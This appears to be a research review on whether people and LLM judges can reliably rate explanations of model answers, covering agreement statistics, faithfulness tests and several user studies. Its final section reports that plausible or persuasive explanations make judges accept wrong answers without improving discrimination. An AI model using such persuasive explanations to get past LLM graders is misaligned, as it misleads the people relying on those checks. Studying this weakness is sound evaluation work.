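# Can people and language models reliably judge explanations of model answers?

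## What it means to judge an explanation, and how reliability is measured

An explanation of a model's answer is any text offered as the reason for it. It may be a rationale, which is a short justification of a single decision, or a full reasoning trace, which is the series of steps a model writes out before or with its final answer. People read these texts to decide whether to believe a large language model (LLM). Increasingly, other language models also read and grade them. An LLM judge is a model prompted to score, compare or check a text, usually one that another model wrote.

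People began using language models as judges because expert readers are scarce, slow and expensive. Older automatic measures are fast, but they mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text, so they often miss deeper nuances, according to Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*. A sound explanation worded differently from the reference scores badly. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that medicine has no single correct paragraph to compare a model's paragraph with, and that one vendor's software alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week.

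*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point. The study collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for the opening questions fell to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. The votes record which answer people preferred, but not whether the reasons in it were sound, and much of the later trouble comes from treating preference as a measure of soundness.

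Zheng and colleagues also describe three ways to ask a judge for an evaluation, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives prompt templates for all three. The judge can score a single text, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A yes-or-no verdict is the coarsest kind of score. The judge can also choose the better of two texts, which picks up small differences but becomes laborious because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Or it can check the text against a reference answer that it is told is correct.

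A small experiment shows how much a reference answer can matter. GPT-4 graded chatbot answers to ten math questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 trials. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 trials. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as the reference. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems alone, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. Ten questions are too few to tell whether the difference between 6 and 3 is real, though the fall from 14 is probably not due to chance. A wrong reference, however, will mislead every judge that receives it.

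### Five properties of an explanation

"Is this a good explanation?" combines several questions. Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is a prime number and it replies, "No, because 7 × 13 = 91."

A rater can ask whether the reasons are true, and here they are, because 7 times 13 is 91. A rater can also ask whether the explanation is complete. "No, because 91 has a small divisor" would also be true, but it leaves out the divisor. An omission is a missing premise, step or fact that the explanation needed. Omissions are hard to mark because nobody writes everything down. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) repeats the point that human explanations are necessarily incomplete for most tasks. A rater therefore needs some prior idea of what the explanation had to include.

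Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, so it depends on the reader. "No, because the digits of 91 add up to an even number" might convince someone in a hurry. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which technical vocabulary can persuade a layperson to accept a diagnosis when a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. A plausibility score therefore means little without a description of the raters.

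An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The model may have answered "No" because its training text contained many statements that 91 only looks prime, and added the multiplication afterwards. The explanation would then be true, complete and plausible, but unfaithful.

The last quality is usefulness, which Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability. An explanation is useful if it helps someone make a better decision or take a sensible action. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also recommend treating explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports of what happened inside the model. These two positions are in tension. The line about 7 × 13 is useful however the model reached its answer, because the reader can check the multiplication. But the origin of a claim about drug interactions matters much more to a patient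 who cannot check it. Usefulness therefore seems to require faithfulness mainly when the reader cannot check the explanation independently.

Faithfulness is the only one of the five that readers cannot judge from the text, however carefully they read. Two models could write the same sentence about 91, one after doing the multiplication and the other after recalling a stock example. Researchers also have no true explanation to compare it with, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) observes, so they change the input and see how the output responds. If a model's explanation is that it called a film review negative because of the word "dreadful," they delete the word and ask again. The result supports the explanation if the verdict changes and counts against it otherwise.

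Even this test is not fully reliable. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, that removing a comma can change its output, and that a model may still predict the sentiment of a review after every emotional word has been removed. They acknowledge that the last behavior can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. It may also mean that the model had a second sufficient basis for its answer, in which case the explanation was only incomplete. Such tests require access to the model and repeated runs. An LLM judge that sees only the finished text can't run them, so its faithfulness score measures something else, most likely plausibility.

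### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent judgments are across repeated runs, wordings and judges. Validity is whether a judgment measures what its users want it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences and links it to two kinds of error. Random error makes repeated measurements vary, which reduces reliability. Systematic error shifts them all in the same direction, which reduces validity, and repeating the measurement will never reveal it.

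LLM judges can have high reliability but poor validity. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test-retest reliability they measured, 0.992 out of 1. But when they showed it every pair of answers in both orders, its choices between the two positions departed from an even split by 19 percentage points, so the position of an answer was consistently influencing its judgments. The reliability figure is also less impressive than it looks because the runs used temperature 0, a setting at which a model's output barely varies.

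Agreement among several judges can mislead in the same way. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three human annotators score legal reasoning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the humans did, but the standard they shared was largely different from the annotators'. Even the LLM judge whose ranking was closest to the human ranking had a correlation with it of only 0.33, where 1 would mean an identical order.

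Most robustness tests check whether a verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as length or formatting. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must also change its verdict when something relevant changes. They edited scientific claims, altering only the style in some and making others stronger than the evidence supported, for instance by widening the population or deleting a "may." Human annotators confirmed the direction of the edits. At comparable settings, seven judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed them after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. The 31.9% may not hold for flaws other than overclaiming. But the reasoning behind the test applies to other flaws too, because a judge that returned the same verdict for every text would score perfectly on the harmless edits and zero on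 the harmful ones.

### Measures of agreement, with an example

Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example that includes such a judge. Experts have read 100 texts and found 5 flawed. Judge A passes all 100, while Judge B flags the 5 flawed texts and 5 sound ones.

Raw agreement is the share of texts on which a judge and the experts give the same verdict. Judge A is wrong about all 5 flawed texts and judge B is wrong about 5 sound ones, so both agree with the experts on 95 of the 100 texts, and raw agreement does not distinguish them.

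Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Write *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement to expect if each rater handed out the same proportion of verdicts as before, but at random. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The experts pass 95% of texts and judge A passes all of them, so they would agree by chance on 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.95 of the texts. Their observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0. Judge B passes 90% of texts and flags 10%, so its chance agreement with the experts is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. Its observed agreement is 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) / 0.14, or about 0.64.

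Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of flawed texts that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of sound texts that it passes.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed texts caught (sensitivity) | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sound texts passed (specificity) | 95 of 95 | 90 of 95 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.64 |
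| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Kappa has a drawback that balanced accuracy avoids: it depends on how common flaws are. Give judge B a new set of 95 flawed and 95 sound texts and let it make errors at the same rates. It catches all 95 flaws and again raises 5 false alarms. Its kappa is now about 0.95 instead of 0.64, though nothing about the judge has changed, while balanced accuracy is still 0.97. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend that measure for this reason, and they add an argument about comparing models. Suppose a fraction *x* of a model's explanations are flawed, and a judge has sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*. The judge will report a flaw rate of

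*y* = *s*·*x* + *f*·(1 − *x*)

so a true difference between two models shrinks by the factor *s* − *f*, which is the same as twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For judge B the factor is about 0.95, and comparisons come through nearly intact. For judge A it is 0: every model looks flawless. Note that judge B still reports 10% flawed texts where the truth is 5%. It is good for ranking models and poor for stating how often they fail.

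Collot and colleagues also dismiss kappa for choosing judges, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. That is fair when someone planted the flaws and knows where they are. But when expert opinion is the only standard, both the judge and the experts can be wrong, and kappa is a reasonable measure of their agreement. It should be reported with raw agreement, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends when one label dominates. For example, two raters who each flag a different text out of 100 agree on the other 98, yet their kappa is slightly below zero.

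Gaps between the two measures can also arise from how ties are treated. Norman and colleagues found that the best judge on the MT-Bench comparisons matched human votes 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance agreement doesn't explain a gap that large, since 85% agreement with three equally common labels gives a kappa of about 0.77. Their 85% leaves out the items that humans called a tie, and the treatment of ties probably accounts for much of the difference.

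For graded scores, rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two raters put texts in the same order, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. It does not measure leniency, a judge's tendency to score higher or pass more items than the human experts it stands in for. A judge that scores every text two points higher than the experts do has a perfect rank correlation with them without matching any of their scores. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the judge gives scores and the experts give yes-or-no labels. It is the probability that the judge scores a random good text above a random bad one, with a tie counting as half, and 0.5 is chance. For a judge that only passes or flags texts, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

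None of these figures can compensate for having too few flawed texts. Judge B's perfect sensitivity is weak evidence, because a judge that catches only half of all flaws would still have a 1 in 32 chance of catching all five. Half of judge B's flags are also false alarms, which its balanced accuracy of 0.97 does not show.

### The human ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, so no judge can agree perfectly with all of them. The most common defense of LLM judges is therefore that a judge need only agree with experts as well as experts agree among themselves. Zheng and colleagues used this defense when they compared 85% agreement between judge and humans with 81% agreement among humans. More recently, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports, for one of its scores, a kappa of 0.77 between judge and humans, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs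 of human experts. The paper cites such results to support using its judges at scale.

A judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is as accurate as they are, provided that everyone's mistakes are independent. Suppose two experts are each right about 90% of yes-or-no items. They then agree on 82% of items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A judge that agrees with each expert on 82% must also be right 90% of the time. An infallible judge would agree with each expert on 90%, so it is misleading to call the experts' 82% a "ceiling" when a judge more accurate than they are can exceed it. But if a polished style misleads the judge and the experts alike, their mistakes are no longer independent, and the ones they share count as agreement, which then rises as accuracy falls.

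The most thorough application is *Judge's Verdict*, by Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA. Three annotators and 54 LLM judges scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with reference answers. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. Thirty-six judges passed the first test, a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The study then added each of these judges to the group of three annotators and measured how many standard deviations its average kappa was from theirs. It classed the 23 judges within one standard deviation as human-like, and the four that agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other as super-consistent.

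Han and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or are oversimplifying hard cases. OpenAI's gpt-5-chat fell below the human range with a kappa of 0.72, behind several older and smaller models, and the method also cannot show whether it judged worse or noticed things that the annotators had missed. The boundary between the classes is uncertain because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. The task was also to match an answer to a reference, which is much easier than finding a bad step in an argument.

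Matching human raters is easier when the raters often disagree with each other. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the human ceiling on one set of answer comparisons was a kappa of 0.920, and the best judge reached 0.753. On 200 technical questions from the Judge's Verdict data, the human figure was only 0.562, and the best judge reached 0.620. If a judge passes by reaching the human ceiling, the best judge passes on the technical questions and fails on the first set, even though its agreement was higher on the first set. Professional raters often disagree too. Physicists who mark solutions step by step disagree with one another, and three urologists in an audit cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered.

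Two panels of raters can each be consistent and still measure different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared an LLM judge's scores with ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and, separately, five crowdworkers. The judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Both panels were reliable by the usual statistics, and one crowdworker's scores predicted the other four's quite well, at about 0.62. But the crowdworkers were evidently not measuring what the experts were, because the crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarized it. The cause of the split remains open, since the experts saw each other's first-round scores before their second round and the crowdworkers did not. Whatever the cause, a researcher with only one of the panels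 would have called the judge good or worthless depending on which panel it was.

People may also vote for answers for the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues found that a rule based only on the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. An LLM judge could reach a fair part of its agreement with human votes the same way, without following the content.

### Replacing one judge with another

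Changing the judge can change a score even when the texts stay the same. To study this effect, Yang and colleagues audited eight judges on the same four datasets. Four were versions of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and four were successive releases from the company MiniMax. The researchers tested whether each larger or newer model was a real improvement on the one before.

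Two of the 18 steps from one model to the next remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next smallest, where accuracy rose from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs, and by less on votes from Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release reliably improved on the one before it. On the technical questions, the largest Qwen3 model matched the human labels slightly less often than the smallest (53% against 60%), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. No judge came first on all four datasets, even with two outside models added for comparison.

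Stronger judges were less biased by the order of the answers. When the two answers swapped places, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models still changed between 12% and 15%.

Polling the same judge several times and taking the majority helped very little, because the repeated verdicts shared their mistakes. For the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors on LLMBar was at least 0.94. A formula that assumes independent votes predicted the juries' accuracy on LLMBar with a median error of 8 percentage points, while a formula that allows for shared errors was off by less than 1. The audit's own example, the smallest model, is weaker evidence. Its accuracy rose only from 46% with one vote to 48% with five, but majority voting can't be expected to help a judge that does no better than chance. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they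 would have been if their votes were independent.

Letting two judges debate changed the verdicts most, raising accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points when the smallest model faced a strong partner. However, when the software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it did not log how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore do not attribute the gain to the debate itself.

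Changing a judge's instructions can change the result even when the model stays the same. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, in an audit of three commercial systems that write up medical visits, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

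## LLM judges and people rate the same explanations

Most studies that find LLM judges close to human raters used tasks such as summarizing text. *XAI-Arena* (2026) cites several that report moderate to strong correlations, and notes that this literature has not focused on explanations of model decisions. The studies that give people and LLM judges the same explanations are mostly small, and their results are mixed.

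### Explanations from compressed models

Developers often compress language models to run them on cheaper hardware. Quantization, a common method, stores each parameter with fewer bits, for instance 4 or 8 instead of 32. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested whether quantization damages the explanations that models give for their own answers. The damage is likely to be slight and human ratings are expensive, so a researcher would want an LLM judge for this kind of job.

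Their user study covered Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each at full precision and in three compressed versions, for 12 versions in all. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a sentence about a choir singing in a church neither implies nor contradicts that the church has cracks in its ceiling. Each version produced two kinds of explanation, a prose justification and a counterfactual example, which is a minimally edited input meant to change the model's answer.

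Forty-eight native English speakers each rated 15 explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence, and at least two people rated each explanation. Three LLM judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B) rated the same explanations. People generally preferred the explanations from full-precision models. They gave prose justifications from those models an average of 3.4 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.8 for justifications from models compressed with a method called AWQ.

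DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed strongly about the trustworthiness of the prose justifications, with a Pearson correlation of 0.862. This measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Gemma3-27B's trustworthiness scores correlated with neither judge's (0.012 and −0.088). Its average scores for the 12 versions all fell between 3.47 and 3.80, so it hardly distinguished them. All three judges agreed moderately or strongly with one another about coherence.

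No judge's scores correlated significantly with the human ratings. DeepSeek-R1 came closest on trustworthiness (*r* = 0.507, *p* = 0.093) and GPT-OSS-120B on coherence (*r* = 0.498, *p* = 0.100). Wang and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, LLM judges cannot substitute for human evaluation.

For the prose justifications, that conclusion goes further than the data support. Each correlation is based on only 12 pairs of average scores, one pair for each model version. With so few pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time. The 95% confidence interval around 0.507 runs from about −0.09 to 0.84, so the data rule out near-perfect agreement between judge and people but are consistent with both a strong relation and none. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive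 Responses?* (2026) has a worse version of this problem because it compares only five models, and even a correlation of 0.67 is not significant.

The two best correlations also depend heavily on one model version, the 32-billion-parameter model compressed with AWQ. People gave it their lowest average on both criteria, and so did DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Recalculating the correlations from the published averages without it gives a different picture:

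| Prose justifications | All 12 versions | Without the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, trustworthiness | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and people, trustworthiness | 0.51 | −0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and people, coherence | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The judges, like people, rated the one conspicuously bad version below the others. They also gave the other 11 versions similar scores, but those scores had little relation to the human ones. This is weak evidence against the judges, because the human averages are noisy too. Each comes from roughly 30 ratings. If single ratings vary by about one point, each average is uncertain by about 0.2 points, and the 11 human averages for trustworthiness differ by hardly more than that. Even an excellent judge would have trouble matching them. There were at least ten times as many individual explanations as versions, so comparing the scores of individual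 explanations would have been a much better test.

The averages across all versions are more informative, because here the gaps are too large to be noise:

| Average trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | People | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose justifications | 3.1 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Counterfactual examples | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

People trusted the two kinds of explanation about equally. All three judges trusted the prose justifications more than people did and the counterfactual examples less, so a researcher could not correct for a judge's leniency by subtracting the same constant from all its scores. On the counterfactuals, the judges also mostly stopped agreeing with one another, and their ratings correlated weakly or negatively with people's. People gave their highest trust score, 4.30, to the counterfactual examples from the largest model at full precision.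 DeepSeek-R1 gave those examples 2.20, lower than its scores for all three compressed versions of the same model.

Part of this gap may arise because the instructions told people to rate only the quality of the edited sentence, and it is unclear what makes an edited sentence trustworthy. Wang and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that judges rely on surface features such as fluency and length when differences are subtle. But in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the word count of an explanation correlated with both human ratings (0.46) and LLM ratings (0.51). If people and judges both favor longer explanations, that would raise their agreement rather than lower it.

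### Ratings compared with predictions

A rating records a reader's impression of an explanation. In forward simulation, the reader instead sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. If the explanation conveys how the model decides, readers who have it should predict better than readers who don't.

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and predictions from the same raters. A small neural network sorted iris flowers into two species, versicolor and virginica, using four measurements. For six flowers, raters saw one of two kinds of explanation or none. The first kind came from LIME, which lists the measurements with a weight for how far each one pushed the decision toward either species. The second showed similar flowers from the training data. The raters predicted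 the species and then scored five statements from 1 to 5, on whether they understood the explanation, were satisfied with it, found it complete, found it useful and trusted it. The raters were 38 people, mostly researchers and students, and two language models, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, each run 38 times.

People and both models rated the missing explanation significantly differently from the real ones on all five statements, and Wang and colleagues report that the models rated it worst. For the real explanations, how well the models matched people depended on the kind of explanation. GPT-4o's ratings of the LIME explanations did not differ significantly from people's on any statement, but its ratings of the similar-flower explanations differed on four of the five. Mistral showed the opposite pattern, differing from people on four statements for LIME and none for the similar flowers.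 People did not significantly prefer either kind on any statement, whereas GPT-4o rated the two kinds significantly differently on all five.

The mismatch between ratings and predictions was clearest for GPT-4o. It rated explanations as useful, but having them did not significantly change its accuracy (*F* = 1.00, where *F* compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them). Yet its usefulness ratings changed greatly (*F* = 5,790). For people, both measures changed, with *F* at 6.47 for accuracy and 29.15 for usefulness. The figure of 5,790 exaggerates how much GPT-4o's ratings changed, because repeated runs of one model vary much less than 38 people do.

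GPT-4o's accuracy may have been flat because it could answer without the explanations. This is likelier than Wang and colleagues' interpretation that it failed to evaluate them. Every rater also saw a table of the average measurements for each species. One flower had petals 5.6 cm long, exactly the virginica average, while the versicolor average is 4.3 cm. The prompt told the models to use only the explanation, but nothing enforced this. The explanations for all six flowers also pointed to the true species, so a rater who knew about irises would have scored as well as one who understood the network. A better forward-simulation test would include inputs that the network gets wrong, because a reader can predict those outputs only by following the explanation.

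*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) got a more encouraging result with a similar mix of tasks. It repeated a psychology experiment with seven language models in place of people. The original participants saw explanations from an app that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's answers for new cases and said how confident they felt. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions. The models did best on the predictions and worst on confidence.

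The models could reproduce a conclusion without predicting as accurately as people, because a conclusion counted as reproduced when the same factor had the same kind of effect, for example when familiar cases were easier than unfamiliar ones. Qwen 2 72B reproduced all the conclusions about prediction, although its accuracy was further from the human figures than its helpfulness ratings were. A researcher who only wants to know which of two explanation methods works better could accept that difference in accuracy. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that the original experiment may have been in the models' training data.

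### Predicting the average rating

The judges described so far worked from instructions alone. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2025) also trained judges on human ratings. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in which an explanation tells someone what would have to change, such as their salary, for a model to decide differently. An online panel of 206 people rated every scenario on eight criteria, including feasibility, completeness, fairness and trust. After removing ten unreliable respondents, the researchers averaged the ratings and labeled each average low, medium or high. This gave 240 items to predict, and they kept a fifth for testing.

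Without training on the ratings, the best model, GPT-4, predicted the right class 63% of the time. After fine-tuning, or further training on examples, the best models reached 85%. The researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4, but they tested Llama 3 70B both ways, and it improved from 57% to 85%.

In the test that produced the 85%, the model had already seen ratings of the same scenarios on other criteria during training. The criteria were strongly related, and a scenario that people found unsatisfying usually scored badly for trust and consistency too, so a model could guess a missing rating from the others. When the researchers held back six whole scenarios from training, the fine-tuned Llama 3 70B still reached 81%. The 81% is the better figure to quote, though six scenarios are very few.

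Domnich and colleagues compare their results with the 33% expected from guessing among three classes, which is too easy a standard for some criteria. They deliberately wrote every scenario clearly, and none averaged below 3.9 out of 6 for understandability. A model trained to predict high scores for understandability will do well whatever the explanation says, and the fine-tuned model got all of these items right. On trust, it got only half right in the unseen scenarios, the same as before training.

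An average over 196 people is very stable, partly because it hides their disagreements. An LLM judge that predicts this average well has learned how a typical member of that panel reacts to this type of explanation, which means it has learned to predict plausibility. This is useful to a designer who wants to know how the public will react to an explanation, and it is much cheaper than a new survey.

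A judge trained on people's ratings is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. For the trust criterion, people rated their belief that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. Anyone with access to the model can test that belief by entering the suggested changes, such as a different salary, and seeing whether the decision changes. The judge learns only whether people expect the changes to work, and where most of them are wrong, it has to repeat their mistake to count as accurate. Using it to select or train explanations would reward those that people find believable. Domnich and colleagues warn that optimizing explanations for the judge could skew them toward what the judge favors.

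The average may not describe any particular reader either. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 70B on the ratings of each of four people from different clusters of respondents. The copies predicted three people's ratings with 87% to 90% accuracy, but the fourth person's with only 66%. Four people are too few to show how common such hard-to-predict raters are. But the result fits a finding in *Play Favorites* (2025) that LLM judges' ratings correlated better with people's on criteria where people agreed with each other.

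### Passages that should justify a legal verdict

LLM judges also seem to match people better when a criterion is concrete. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and three LLM judges assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The judges' verdicts were similar to people's on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested an action. On brevity, which is more a matter of taste, the judges passed about 90% of the explanations, while people passed 58%.

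Judging whether a set of facts is enough to establish a legal violation takes expertise, even though the question also seems concrete. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, trained a classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used two automatic methods to extract the passages that had most influenced the classifier. For ten cases, one legal expert also marked the passages they thought supported the outcome. A second expert read each of the 30 sets of passages without the rest of the case, and decided whether the set supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one.

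The expert rejected most of the automatic extracts. One method failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and the other in seven. Many extracts were fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an", and the expert described one set as random words. The method that failed in seven cases had the best scores on two standard measures of faithfulness, which test how the classifier's confidence changes when it is given only the extracted passages or everything except them. Its passages may well have driven the classifier's predictions without giving a lawyer any reason to believe those predictions.

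Three open models then answered the same two questions about the 30 sets. They easily rejected the random words, but their agreement with the expert over all 30 sets was at best fair. The highest Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.40, for Llama 3.1 70B on sufficiency. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71, or from almost no agreement to substantial agreement. Namazov and colleagues report 18 kappas across the three models, two questions and three prompts, and only two have intervals entirely above zero. Gemma 2 27B scored −0.23 on support with the simplest prompt, worse than chance, though its interval includes zero.

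Showing the models the expert's verdicts on other cases did not reliably help. Gemma's kappa on sufficiency rose from −0.03 to 0.20, while Llama's fell from 0.40 to 0.30. With only 30 sets, both changes could be noise. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals indicate, because the 30 sets are three versions of the same ten cases and a single expert supplied the reference verdicts. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well today's best models would do.

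When the prompt included polished versions of the expert's comments on other cases, Mixtral and Gemma agreed with each other on sufficiency far more than with the expert. Their kappa was 0.87 with each other, compared with 0.19 and 0.21 with the expert.

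## Persuasive explanations of wrong answers and wrong verdicts

An LLM judge's input often includes an explanation, even when the judge only has to decide whether an answer is correct. The explanation may help by pointing to the evidence. But models also write convincing explanations of wrong answers, and a judge that marks those answers correct will overstate the model's accuracy.

### One answer, several explanations

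Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured this effect with 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct."

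Only the text accompanying each answer changed between conditions. In one condition, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a plain justification of each answer in 80 to 100 words. For a question about which country on a chart had the second-lowest income per head, for instance, it described where the two lowest lines ended and named Ethiopia. In another condition, judges saw the reasoning trace that the model had produced along with its answer. The persuasive condition used rewrites of that trace in 41 styles, including compliments, threats and appeals to authority. The two controls were a vacuous text about "key visual elements" that would fit any image and a trace from a different question in the same field.

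The 14 judges were eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and six proprietary models from Google and OpenAI. On average, they rejected these shares of the answers:

| Accompanying text | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |
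| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Trace from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Even without an explanation, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The questions were hard for them, and they averaged only 52% correct when answering all 180 themselves. With an ordinary justification, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by another 13 percentage points. Judges who had called an answer "definitely incorrect" accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation. They did so 10% of the time with the vacuous text, which roughly indicates how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

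The controls show that the judges responded to the content of the explanations. Text that only looked like an explanation made them slightly stricter. A trace from another question made them reject over half of the correct answers, although they were asked only whether the final answer was correct. For both correct and wrong answers, the judges' verdicts partly followed the quality of the argument.

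Adding persuasive techniques to the plain justifications did not move the judges any further. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 styles contained, and their ratings did not correlate with how far each style moved the judges. This does not show that rhetoric alone is harmless, because every rewrite had to keep the evidence from the original trace.

### More lenient, but no better at telling right from wrong

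Judges with an explanation also rejected fewer correct answers, which is an improvement. Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, called discriminability or *d*′, from its criterion *c*, which is lower the more readily it accepts. If *r*ᵥ is the share of wrong answers it rejects and *r*꜀ the share of correct ones, then

*d*′ = z(*r*ᵥ) − z(*r*꜀)  and  *c* = ½ [z(*r*ᵥ) + z(*r*꜀)]

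where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Take Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. Plain justifications cut its rejections from 40.6% to 17.7% of the wrong answers and from 20.7% to 4.8% of the correct ones. Its criterion fell from −0.53 to −1.30, while *d*′ rose a little, from 0.58 to 0.74. It distinguished the answers about as well as before, but now it accepted nearly all of them.

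Across all judges, plausible explanations lowered the criterion by 0.39 to 0.45 on average and changed discriminability (*d*′) by less than 0.1. Cai and colleagues call this plausibility capture. The evidence that the criterion changed is much firmer than the evidence that discriminability didn't. For plain justifications, the 95% interval for the change in *d*′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and *d*′ started at only about 0.5, judging by the average rates, so the explanations could have made the judges considerably better or worse at the task without this experiment detecting it.

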